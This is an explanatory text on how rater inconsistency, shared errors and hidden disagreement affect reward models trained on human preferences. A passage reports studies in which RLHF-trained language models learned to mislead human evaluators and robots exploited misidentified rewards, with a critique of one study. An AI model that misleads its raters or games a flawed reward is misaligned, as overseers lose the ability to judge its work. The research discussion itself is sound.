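One study tested whether a small difference in reward between two answers indicates that raters split over them. It measured this with AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen split comparison has a smaller reward difference than a randomly chosen comparison without a split. Guessing gives 0.5, and the four models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. For a related kind of reward model, which predicts scores from 1 to 5, the average difference between the two answers on HelpSteer2 was 1.57 when raters agreed on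 a winner, 1.34 when they were strongly divided, and 0.86 when most saw a tie.

Using majority labels removes disagreement between raters from the data before training starts. In the running example, the majority label is A for both pair 1, where everyone agreed, and pair 7, where R3 disagreed. Training on every label keeps that information but didn't solve the problem, because a model that gives each answer a single reward can only show a split as a small difference in reward, which it should also produce for two equally good answers. A model that predicted both an average reward and a spread for each answer reached 0.62 on MultiPref and predicted preferences just as accurately.

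### Asking the same rater again

A developer can separate a rater's own inconsistency from differences between raters by having raters repeat comparisons. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind. In the main study, people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, where only one answer in each pair used stored information about the person. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

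| First judgement | Same answer preferred again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 74% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 59% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68% |

The participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the 24 changes may have been to a tie rather than a reversal. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that strong preferences will be more stable than slight ones, but with so few repeats the difference between 74% and 59% could be chance. The researchers nevertheless decided to use only "much better" judgements for their reward model, which left 291 of the 673 preferences that passed their quality checks.

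A self-agreement rate of 68% is low. It is within the range of 63% to 77% that OpenAI and Anthropic reported for agreement between different people, although the tasks differed. If chance affects each label independently, raters cannot, on average, agree with each other more often than they agree with themselves.

The developer can investigate why raters disagree by having them label some comparisons twice. In the running example, pairs of raters agree 73% of the time. If raters also matched their own earlier labels about 73% of the time, inconsistency alone could explain the disagreements. If they matched their earlier labels 95% of the time, most of the disagreements would come from lasting differences between raters. The repeats should come after a delay, because raters who remember their earlier answers will look more consistent than they are.

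The disagreements over similarity in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* look more like lasting differences between raters. Raters were highly consistent when they saw the same pair again after a long delay with the order reversed. But the correlation between raters was 0.69 for similarity of form and only 0.45 for similarity of meaning. This suggests that people had stable but different ideas of what makes two texts similar in meaning. They may be less consistent when they judge which text is better.

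A rater can also contradict themselves without seeing any comparison twice, by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. No reward function can match all three labels, because A would need a higher reward than C and also a lower one. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested people for such cycles and for unstable preferences, and found that even qualified raters were often inconsistent when the questions were complex and the answers were all good.

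### Inconsistent scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

Most public preference data sets contain few repeated items. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore searched two data sets for cases where one person had scored nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, about 1,500 people from 75 countries scored chatbot answers. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were on a scale from 0 to 100.

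The researchers used a language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, and kept pairs of prompts with a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where no one had rated the same prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if a rater's two scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (19.9%), as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

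There are reasons to doubt both percentages. In an appendix, the researchers count 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM at the same threshold and call 54.9% of them inconsistent, which is hard to reconcile with 19.9%. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that in four of these pairs the two prompts differ in meaning. In one pair, one prompt is about how a school records grades and the other is about what personal details it keeps about pupils, so a rater has good reason to score them differently.

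The three pairs with the same meaning are better evidence. A rater's two scores for these pairs differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time and by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person gave 93 to a request for help finding weaknesses in an app and 12 to a reworded version. The share of differences above 30 points ranged from 5% for two questions about bank executives to 24% for two requests about bypassing a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

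PRISM also contained 44 cases in which a rater saw the same chatbot give the same answer to the same prompt more than once, and scored it at least 15 points differently. The average difference was 35 points. The researchers classified each case based on the topic, the quality of the answer, the pattern of scores, whether several standards might conflict, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference at all.

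| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 (57%) | A standard reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Preference formed on the spot | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about Kanye West | 87, 54 |
| Mistake in the rating | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeats the question | 47, 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a political statement | 63, 85 |

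These shares don't show how common each problem is among all repeated items, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected only cases with large differences. They also classified the cases themselves and acknowledge that others might classify some differently. They defined the "no real preference" group partly by whether the content gave people anything to have a preference about. All 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk went into that group, which the researchers take as support for their categories, but this result follows largely from the definition. A reply to "Hello" may also deserve different scores at different points in a conversation.

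The researchers also examined whether inconsistency changes the overall verdict on harm, using a different measure that does not depend on repeated items. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation among the same number of that person's scores chosen at random, so a lower ratio means more consistent scoring. The half of the raters with the lower ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half.

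The 13-point figure is the difference between the two halves of the raters, although the abstract describes it as the effect of removing inconsistent raters. If both halves scored the same number of prompts, removing one would change the overall mean by about 6.6 points. A high ratio doesn't always indicate inconsistency, because a theme contains both mild and serious requests, which a careful rater should score differently.

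The researchers imitated the small panels that developers often use by repeatedly drawing five raters per prompt and taking a majority vote on whether the prompt was harmful. They report that leaving out inconsistent raters flipped 18.6% of the verdicts. In the detailed results, 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did, but it is unclear how these counts relate to the 18.6%. Two random panels may also reach different verdicts when opinion is almost evenly divided, so inconsistency may not have caused every flip.

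Ghafouri and colleagues respond to several objections:

- **Better noise models could handle the problem.** They accept that a model could include separate parameters for each rater and item. However, they argue that an answer with no preference behind it needs different treatment from an unstable preference, and that ordinary noise models are badly suited to errors that lean towards lower harm scores.
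- **The errors average out in large data sets.** They reply that random errors do, but errors caused by wording or context may not.
- **The raters were just inattentive.** They reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and score clear cases consistently. Age, politics and other personal traits barely predicted it. This makes simple carelessness less likely, although attention checks miss brief lapses.
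- **Checking is too expensive.** They reply that even a small set of repeated items is informative.
- **Human feedback will matter less as training methods change.** They call this an open possibility, but expect human judgements to remain important in safety training and personalisation.
- **The problem may be rare or harmless in practice.** They agree that its extent and its effect on trained models are unknown. They also leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

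### Scoring, choosing and accepting

These results come from scores, but a reward model usually learns from comparisons. A rater's harsh or generous mood largely cancels out in a comparison, so unstable scores don't prove that comparisons are equally unstable.

People's scores can also rank two options in the opposite order from their choices. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1971 study by Lichtenstein and Slovic, in which people chose one option over another but gave the rejected one a higher number. Shah and colleagues also found that comparisons calculated from scores contained more errors than direct comparisons. Neither study used chatbot answers, so it is uncertain how often scoring and choosing would favour different answers from a chatbot.

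A comparison also requires a choice between answers that may both be fine. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. The study removed the forced choice. For each of 107 prompts, three of the 20 participants in Malaysia marked each of three chatbot answers as acceptable or not and gave a short reason. The prompts covered topics from Malaysian online discussions on which people's backgrounds might affect their views.

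The participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), a majority accepted at least two answers. On 23 prompts, all three participants accepted two or more answers. Choosing only the most popular answer would hide this. For example, the answers labelled C were the most popular on only 14 prompts, but a majority accepted them on 73.

Chua and colleagues see this as evidence that several answers can be valid from different cultural viewpoints. However, a figure close to 79% would be expected even without such viewpoints. If each participant independently had a 65% chance of accepting each answer, about 80% of prompts would have at least two answers with majority support. The written reasons are better evidence. In one case, participants accepted an answer that presented a village proverb as a gentle invitation to follow local custom rather than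 an insult.

The study shows that a forced choice doesn't record whether the rater found each answer acceptable. When R3 chose B on pair 7, R3 may have thought A was unacceptable or may have been happy with either, and the label would be the same. The study doesn't show that people would choose at random between acceptable answers, since a person can accept both and still strongly prefer one.

### Checks for telling the causes apart

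Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in another session. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to identify someone who answers at random but not to estimate a rater's consistency precisely. A rater who is consistent 80% of the time could easily give the same answer on 12 to 19 of 20 repeats.

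To test the effect of wording, the developer must change the wording without changing the question. "Is this response helpful?" can be reworded as "Does this response assist the user effectively?", but adding "and complete" to "Is this response accurate?" introduces a new standard. It also helps to change one thing at a time, because if a rater sees a comparison again with both the wording and the order of the responses changed, a different label could be due to either change or to ordinary inconsistency.

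In the running example, the developer could ask R2 and R3 to judge pairs 7 to 10 again. If both were choosing at random, they would have a 1 in 256 chance of repeating all eight labels, so a perfect match would make random answers very unlikely. The developer could then ask for their reasons. R2 might say that the other answers were too long, or reveal a misunderstanding of the instructions. These reasons may be unreliable, because people can invent a plausible explanation for a careless choice.

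| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the comparison after a delay | Random answers, close pairs and unsettled preferences | Stable misunderstandings and which kind of inconsistency is present |
| Reword the question | Judgements that depend on particular words | A rater who reads every version in the same unintended way |
| Swap the order of the answers | A habit of choosing the first or second answer | Biases unrelated to position, such as a preference for length |
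| Ask for reasons | Unclear instructions, different readings of a word and different values | Careless choices explained afterwards |
| Include a pair with an obvious answer | Severe inattention | Occasional lapses on harder pairs |
| Allow "about the same" or "cannot judge" | Close pairs and missing preferences | Raters who choose an answer anyway |

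## What rater error does to the information in comparisons

Suppose repeated labels and the raters' reasons convince the developer that R1, R2 and R3 want the same thing from a chatbot. Each comparison then has a right answer, and every disagreement means somebody made a mistake. The error rate η is the probability that a label is wrong. Nobody knows the right answers, so the developer cannot count the mistakes, but can estimate η from how often the raters agree.

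### From agreement to an error rate

Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If they make independent mistakes at the same rate, the probability of agreement is

P = (1 − η)² + η² = 1 − 2η + 2η²

When the researcher assigns the letters A and B at random, alpha is about 2P − 1. Putting in the formula for P gives

α ≈ 1 − 4η + 4η² = (1 − 2η)²

and solving for the error rate gives η ≈ (1 − √α) / 2.

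In the running example, pairs of raters agree 73.3% of the time, so 2P − 1 is 0.467. Its square root is 0.683, so the error rate η is (1 − 0.683) / 2, or about 0.16. By the same calculation, the 72.6% agreement among OpenAI's InstructGPT raters implies an error rate of 16%, and Anthropic's figure of about 63% implies 25%.

Because of the square, even careful raters can have a low alpha. Raters who are wrong on 10% of comparisons agree 82% of the time, which gives an alpha of 0.64, low enough for a content analyst to discard the data. An alpha of 0.8 requires an error rate of about 5%.

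The majority of three raters is right when at least two of them are, which has probability (1 − η)³ + 3η(1 − η)². With the running example's error rate this is about 93%, and with five raters it would be about 97%. These figures average over unanimous and split votes. With three raters, a unanimous answer is right more than 99% of the time, but a two-to-one majority is right only 84% of the time, the same as a single rater, because two opposing labels cancel out and leave one. The two-to-one majorities on pairs 7 to 10 match F twice and G twice, so voting leaves the two candidates tied.

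### When the assumptions fail

The estimate of 0.16 depends on several assumptions:

| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| Each comparison has a right answer | Differences in taste count as mistakes |
| Raters are right more often than wrong | An error rate of 84% gives the same agreement as 16%, and voting makes the answers worse |
| The letters A and B are random | Alpha differs from 2P − 1, so the developer must calculate η from P |
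| All raters have the same error rate | The estimate of η is too high: error rates of 5%, 5% and 40% average 17%, but the formula gives 19% |
| All comparisons are equally hard | The estimate of η is too low |
| Raters make mistakes independently | The estimate of η is usually too low, and voting cannot remove the shared mistakes |

The assumption that all comparisons are equally difficult is especially unrealistic, since raters make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality. Suppose that four comparisons in ten are so easy that nobody gets them wrong, and that each rater is wrong a third of the time on the other six. Two raters would still agree 73.3% of the time, as in the running example. But a single rater would be right 80% of the time instead of 84%, and a majority of three 84% instead of 93%.

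### The ceiling on concordance

Rater error also affects how well a candidate reward function seems to do. Let c be a candidate's true concordance, the share of comparisons on which it ranks the right answer higher. A label matches the candidate when both are right or both are wrong, so

observed concordance = c(1 − η) + (1 − c)η = η + (1 − 2η)c

A perfect candidate has c = 1, so its observed concordance is 1 − η, or 84% in the running example. A developer who didn't know about this ceiling might reject a perfect reward function because it failed to match 16% of the labels. If a reward model matches new single labels more often than the ceiling allows, either the estimate of η is too high or the model has learned mistakes that the raters share.

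Classifiers have a similar limit. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), researchers trained classifiers to sort chatbot answers by how certain they sounded. A single human rater matched the final category between 79% and 93% of the time, depending on the language, and the classifiers did only slightly worse. An accuracy of 80% may therefore be close to the highest a classifier can score against such labels.

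Rater error also shrinks the observed gap between two candidates. The η at the front of the formula is the same for both and cancels out, so the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − 2η), which is roughly the square root of alpha. With η at 0.16, candidates that are right on 90% and 80% of comparisons match about 77% and 70% of labels, so the true gap of 10 points shrinks to 6.8. An error rate of 25% would shrink it to 5. The better candidate still comes out ahead on average, but the developer needs more comparisons to see the difference.

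F and G each match 24 of the 30 labels, or 80%, so the formula gives both a true concordance of 94%. Both values cannot be correct, because F and G give opposite answers on four of the ten pairs, and exactly one of them is right on each of those. Even if both are right on the other six pairs, their true concordances average only 80%.

The formula is wrong here because it assumes that raters' mistakes are unrelated to which pairs a candidate gets right. In the running example, every split falls on a pair where F and G disagree. Something similar can easily happen with real data, because candidates and raters both tend to disagree on hard comparisons. The gap between two candidates depends only on the pairs where they disagree, so what matters is the raters' error rate on those pairs. If raters are wrong a third of the time on them, the gap shrinks to a third of its true size, and if they are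 guessing, it disappears.

### What mistakes reveal about the size of a reward

Mistakes can also add information. If raters never made mistakes, even unlimited labels would show only which of two behaviours has the higher reward, not by how much. Suppose answer A has a reward of 2 and answer B has a reward of 1. Error-free raters would make the same choices if A's reward were 5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, A beats B in 73% of labels when its reward is 2 and in 98% when its reward is 5. With enough labels, a developer can calculate the difference in reward from the share that A wins.

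In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove that unlimited Bradley–Terry comparisons between all possible clips of behaviour determine the reward of every step that can occur, if the amount of noise is known. These noisy comparisons therefore carry more information than error-free ones, which always leave the scale of the reward open and in some environments leave open almost everything except the order of the clips.

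This result depends on raters making more mistakes when the rewards are closer. If they were wrong 16% of the time on every comparison, as in the calculations above, the better answer would get 84% of the labels however large the difference was, and we could again learn only the order of the rewards from the labels. Skalse and colleagues warn that their result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

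Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example in which the best action depends on how much better one outcome is than another. A system can play safe and receive 0, or take a risk that has an equal chance of winning 11 points and losing 10. The risk gains half a point on average, so the system should take it. If the win is worth only 9 points, the risk loses half a point on average, and the system should play safe. Error-free raters who compare the outcomes would rank winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing in both cases, so their labels could never show which action is better.

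Bradley–Terry noise would distinguish the two cases in theory, but hardly in practice. Raters would prefer the safe outcome to the win about once in 60,000 labels if the win is worth 11 points, and about once in 8,000 if it is worth 9. Even a few careless answers would hide this difference. If 10% of answers were random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the safe outcome would get about 5% of the labels in both cases.

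### Reward size and rater noise

Even with the right form of noise, a win rate cannot show whether the raters are careful or the rewards far apart. To make this explicit, the Bradley–Terry formula can include a number β that says how closely the labels follow the reward:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βd))

Only the product of β and the reward difference d affects the labels, so the same win rate of 73% has more than one reading:

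| Raters | β | Difference in reward, d | β × d | Share of labels for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 73% |
| Careless | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 73% |

Collecting more labels would make the 73% estimate more precise but wouldn't help to choose between the two rows. It would, however, help determine the ratios between differences in reward. If another pair has a win rate of 95%, its difference in reward is about three times as large, whichever value of β is right.

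The missing scale is often harmless, because doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour earns the most. It matters when the developer combines the learned reward with something else. Suppose A is 100 words longer than B, and the developer subtracts 0.01 points per word to keep answers short. This penalty costs A 1 point relative to B, so B now wins if the raters are careful and A's advantage was only 0.5, but A still wins if they are careless and its advantage was 2.

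The scale also matters if β varies between topics. If raters judge poems carefully and code carelessly, a model with one β for both will underestimate the differences in quality between programs.

### What clips of behaviour leave open

People who judge robots or game-playing systems usually watch short clips. Researchers typically apply the Bradley–Terry model to the total reward within each clip, which Knox and colleagues call the partial return. The partial return ignores how promising the situation is when the clip ends. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, and two clips, each two steps long, start with the robot three steps from the goal. In one clip the robot walks towards the goal and ends one step away. In the other it walks away from the goal and ends five steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the model predicts that raters will split evenly,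 although most people would surely prefer the clip in which the robot approaches the goal.

Knox and colleagues instead suggest using regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour from the same starting point. The best possible total from three steps away is −3. The robot that approaches the goal has lost 2 points and must lose 1 more, a total of −3, so its regret is 0. The robot that walks away has lost 2 and must lose 5 more, a total of −7, so its regret is 4.

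Partial return can even fail to settle whether the robot should reach the goal. If each step earned 1 point instead of costing 1, the total for every two-step clip would rise by 4. The differences between clips would stay the same, and so would the predicted labels, with or without noise. But a robot trained on the new reward would avoid the goal for as long as possible, because it would stop earning points once it got there. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing clips of different lengths. If raters could compare a single step with an empty clip, their choices would show whether the step's reward is positive or negative.

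If raters choose by regret, unlimited comparisons of equal-length clips are enough to find a reward function with the same best behaviours as the true one, even when the raters make no mistakes. Knox and colleagues proved this and also tested whether people choose that way. They taught Mechanical Turk workers a game in which a van earns 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. After removing people who seemed not to understand the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model fit these preferences better than the partial return model, but neither predicted individual choices well. The geometric average probability of the choices people made was about 57% under the regret model, compared with 54% under partial return and 50% for guessing (calculated from the published losses).

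The proof also requires raters to know what the best behaviour is. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) describe a rater who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. The rater prefers a clip in which the robot moves left, wrongly believing that it will reappear on the right if it leaves the grid on the left. An algorithm that assumes raters choose by regret, and that correctly models the left side as a dead end, will infer that something valuable is there. Marklund and Van Roy propose adding the rater's estimate of future reward to the partial return, so that the algorithm can learn the mistaken belief separately from the goal.

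Some differences between reward functions don't matter. Suppose two reward functions are identical except that one gives a robot 5 extra points for entering a room and takes them back when it leaves or when the run ends. The extra points cancel out, so both functions give every complete run the same total. Comparisons of complete runs cannot distinguish them, but the developer doesn't need to. Skalse and colleagues point out that an ambiguity is a problem only if the remaining reward functions lead to different results in the intended use. A change of environment can make a harmless ambiguity serious. Comparisons collected in a simulator provide no information about situations that cannot occur there, so the learned reward in those situations depends on the learning algorithm instead of the raters.

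### Errors that raters share

Averaging labels cannot remove mistakes that raters have in common. Suppose that on 15% of comparisons the worse answer looks better, perhaps because it is longer or sounds more confident, and each rater picks it 84% of the time. On the other 85%, each rater picks the right answer 84% of the time. Two raters agree 73% of the time on both kinds of comparison, so alpha stays at about 0.47 and the formula still gives an error rate of 16%. The real error rate is 26%, and majority voting helps much less than expected:

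| Number of raters | Majority right if errors are independent | Majority right with the shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 74% |
| 3 | 93% | 80% |
| 5 | 97% | 83% |
| Very many | 100% | 85% |

The shared error can also rank the worse of two candidate reward functions above the better one. A reward function that always picks the right answer would match 74% of the labels. One that always picks the better-looking answer would match 84%, although it is wrong on 15% of comparisons. More labels would make the developer more confident in the worse candidate.

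There is some evidence for such errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite earlier studies in which people approved of flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or wordy. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* reports overreliance on confidently worded answers in more than one language.

Wen and colleagues also measured how well raters agreed with each other and with the truth. They gave ten computer science and electronic engineering students up to ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and let them run it on their own test cases. The students' ratings correlated at 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with whether the program passed all the official tests. If the ratings had only the truth in common, they would correlate with each other at about 0.49², or 0.24, so the students seem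 to have missed many of the same faults. In a pilot study they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and a check that ran only the two easiest official tests predicted their ratings better than actual correctness did.

The researchers then examined whether reinforcement learning makes a language model's mistakes harder to spot. They trained one model to write programs, rewarding it for passing the two easiest tests. Other models answered questions about long stories, and reward models trained on human judgements scored their answers. Raters had three minutes to decide which of two answers to each question was correct.

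| Task | Raters' error rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Stories, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Stories, reward model for this task | 42.9% | 58.5% |

In the last row, raters were wrong more often than right, so majority voting would lower accuracy. If their mistakes were independent, a majority of three would be right 37% of the time, compared with 41.5% for one rater.

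It is disputed whether ordinary training would have the same effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found that the training program cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer, and that the reward models never saw the stories at all. The language model could hardly learn to be correct, so training was more likely to teach it to sound convincing. When they provided the full stories, used a newer model and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

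The critics corrected only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human study. They accept that training on human feedback can encourage models to mislead people, but they doubt that this experiment shows how often it happens. Their criticism doesn't change the finding that the raters misjudged many of the answers they saw. However, the language models had only about seven billion parameters, so the error rates may be different for the much larger systems in use today.

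Sometimes raters share an error because none of them can see what matters. The post *When Your AIs Deceive You* describes a theoretical paper that proves learning from human feedback can fail in two ways, one of which is deception. In the comments, one of the researchers explains that reversing the Bradley–Terry formula recovers how people value what they observe, and agrees that even perfect knowledge of those values would not solve the problem.

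A developer can detect errors that raters share only by using correct answers from another source. Wen and colleagues could measure shared errors because the programs came with an average of 34 tests each, and three to five people had worked out the answers to the story questions without a time limit. A developer could send a sample of comparisons to experts with more time and information, and check whether the original raters' mistakes favour longer or more confident answers.

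### Label errors and distracting features

A reward model can also learn the wrong reward function from raters who are nearly always right. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this on simulated robots. They generated the labels from a known reward function, so they could control the errors exactly.

In one task, a robot arm had to reach a target. The reward model learned from 52,326 error-free comparisons and ranked 96.6% of new pairs correctly. But a robot trained on it reached the target only 10% of the time, compared with 83% for a robot trained on the true reward. The first robot folded its arm and spun very fast. Speed happened to correlate slightly with success in the training clips, so the reward model rewarded it. Tien and colleagues call such features distractors, since they have no effect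 on the true reward. Length could be a distractor for a chatbot if the better answers in the data happened to be longer.

The researchers then added several kinds of rater error. Even random mistakes made the trained robots much worse, while the reward models' accuracy on new comparisons stayed high. With Bradley–Terry noise, fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong. Increasing the number of noisy comparisons seemed to make the results worse, although the share of wrong labels stayed about the same.

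Errors did the most damage when combined with distractors. In a task where a robot feeds a person, Tien and colleagues measured how far the robot's behaviour after training differed from the behaviour in the comparisons. Noisy labels raised this difference from 4.7 to 13.2 with distractors, but only from 7.0 to 8.0 without them. Compared with reward models trained on perfect labels, those trained on noisy labels were slightly closer to the true reward on the original clips but further from it on the behaviour that training produced. These figures are averages over only three runs, and real people's mistakes may follow a different pattern.

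Two of the four kinds of error produced reward models that did at least as well on new comparisons as the model trained on perfect labels, yet led to far worse behaviour. A developer who chooses between candidates by their concordance could therefore pick one of these models. To catch the problem before full training, the developer would need labels on the unusual behaviours that each candidate rewards, such as an arm spinning at high speed.

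## When raters want different things

The error rates in the previous section make sense only if each comparison has a right answer. If raters R2 and R3 want different things from a chatbot, the developer must choose a rule for combining their preferences. A developer who trains one reward model on everyone's labels has already chosen one, probably without knowing it.

### Two populations with the same labels

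Suppose a developer asks many people to choose between two answers, X and Y, and 60% of their choices are X. Two different populations could have produced this result. In population 1, everyone slightly prefers X, but the answers are so close that each person picks X only 60% of the time. In population 2, 60% of people always pick X and 40% always pick Y.

With one label per rater, nobody can tell the two populations apart. Two raters both pick X with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% and both pick Y with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so they agree 52% of the time in either population. Recruiting more raters would only make the 60% more precise. The difference appears when the same rater answers twice:

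| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for X | 60% | 60% |
| Agreement between two raters | 52% | 52% |
| Agreement of a rater with their own earlier label | 52% | 100% |

In this extreme case, asking ten raters twice is enough, because the chance that all ten repeat their first label in population 1 is about 0.1%.

Repeating the question can show a developer that people are divided, but the developer may also need to know how much they care. Suppose that in population 2, each person in the majority gains 1 point from getting X instead of Y, and each person in the minority gains 5 points from getting Y instead of X. Choosing X instead of Y then changes the average benefit by 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4 points, so Y is better on average. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled labels still gives X a higher reward than Y, by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Repeating the question wouldn't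 correct this, because when people always give the same answer, their answers don't show how much they care.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a more realistic version. A company trains a chatbot to help school students apply to college and asks its customers which answers they prefer. Most customers come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. The chatbot learns to leave it out, so the majority have slightly less to read, but the other students may miss their chance to go to college.

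### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater was or which instructions they followed. They prove that when there is hidden context, a Bradley–Terry model ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited labels, with every pair compared equally often.

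This happens because, at the best fit, the model predicts the same number of wins for each option as it actually had. A higher reward means more predicted wins, so the options with the most actual wins must receive the highest rewards.

The researchers' example has three options, here called K, L and M. The table shows what each is worth to three groups of raters, who always pick the option worth more to them.

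| Share of raters | K | L | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average worth | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

K has by far the highest average, and it beats each of L and M in 60% of comparisons. L beats K in 40% of comparisons and M in 90%, so it wins 65% on average, against 60% for K and 25% for M. The fitted rewards are about 1.17 for L, 1.03 for K and 0 for M. The model therefore predicts that L would beat K 54% of the time, although raters preferred K 60% of the time.

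L comes first only because it does so well against M, so the result depends on how often M appears. If the developer drew answers at random from a pool in which fewer than a quarter were M, K would come first. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which raising one response's share of the pool from 2% to 4% swaps the order of the other two. The effect remains even with unlimited labels. The paper analyses direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot on the labels without a separate reward model but also ranks answers by Borda count.

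Borda count can also favour an option that hardly anyone likes much. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally large groups comparing summaries. One group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. On average, long and short summaries are each worth 1.33 points and medium ones 1 point. But medium summaries win about 50.3% of comparisons against each of the others, so they receive the highest reward.

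The researchers looked for the same effect in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric car for their next vehicle. They estimated a reward for each of the four possible answers in three political groups. Borda count ranked the third answer first, although it was no group's favourite. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. The evidence is indirect because the participants described themselves rather than comparing options, and the comparisons came from a model fitted to the survey.

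Raters who understand the rule can exploit it. In the example with K, L and M, the 60% who like K best could claim to prefer M to L. L would then beat M in only 30% of comparisons instead of 90%, and K would come first.

Pooling is harmless under some conditions. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count and the average rank options in the same order if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. These conditions fit random error reasonably well but fit controversy poorly, because people are then divided over some options and agree about others.

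Even a better algorithm could not always recover the average. Suppose one option is worth 0 to everybody, and a second is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, for an average of 1. If the second option were instead worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, its average would be −1. Raters who always pick what they prefer would split evenly in both cases, so no method could work out from their labels which option is better on average.

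Whether a developer should want the average is debatable. Borda count gives less weight to extreme values, which hurts the students who need the grant. But as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, catering to whichever group has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Learning a distribution of rewards

To make disagreement visible, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model that gives each answer a range of possible rewards. One version predicts an average and a spread. The other predicts a probability for each of ten reward levels. Training adjusts these distributions until the chance that a reward drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B matches how often raters preferred A. With averages m and spreads s, this chance is

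P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (m(A) − m(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one. If people disagree about A, its spread should be large, and its comparisons with other answers should be closer to even than its average suggests.

The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's public preference data, where some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The two sets contained different kinds of request, so a model could have guessed from the request whether the rater was judging helpfulness or harm. To prevent this, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the other criterion. Then, on 187 requests designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers, they counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one.

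| Reward model | Labels used | Favours the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, cautious score | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten levels, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

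An answer's reward has only a 1% chance of falling below its cautious score. A harmful answer to a dangerous request rates well for helpfulness and badly for harmlessness, so its reward distribution is wide and its cautious score is low. Without the cautious score, both new models did worse than the standard one. The gain came from identifying answers whose labels conflicted and then avoiding them. Caution is appropriate when helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness, but on matters of taste it would steer the chatbot towards answers that nobody minds.

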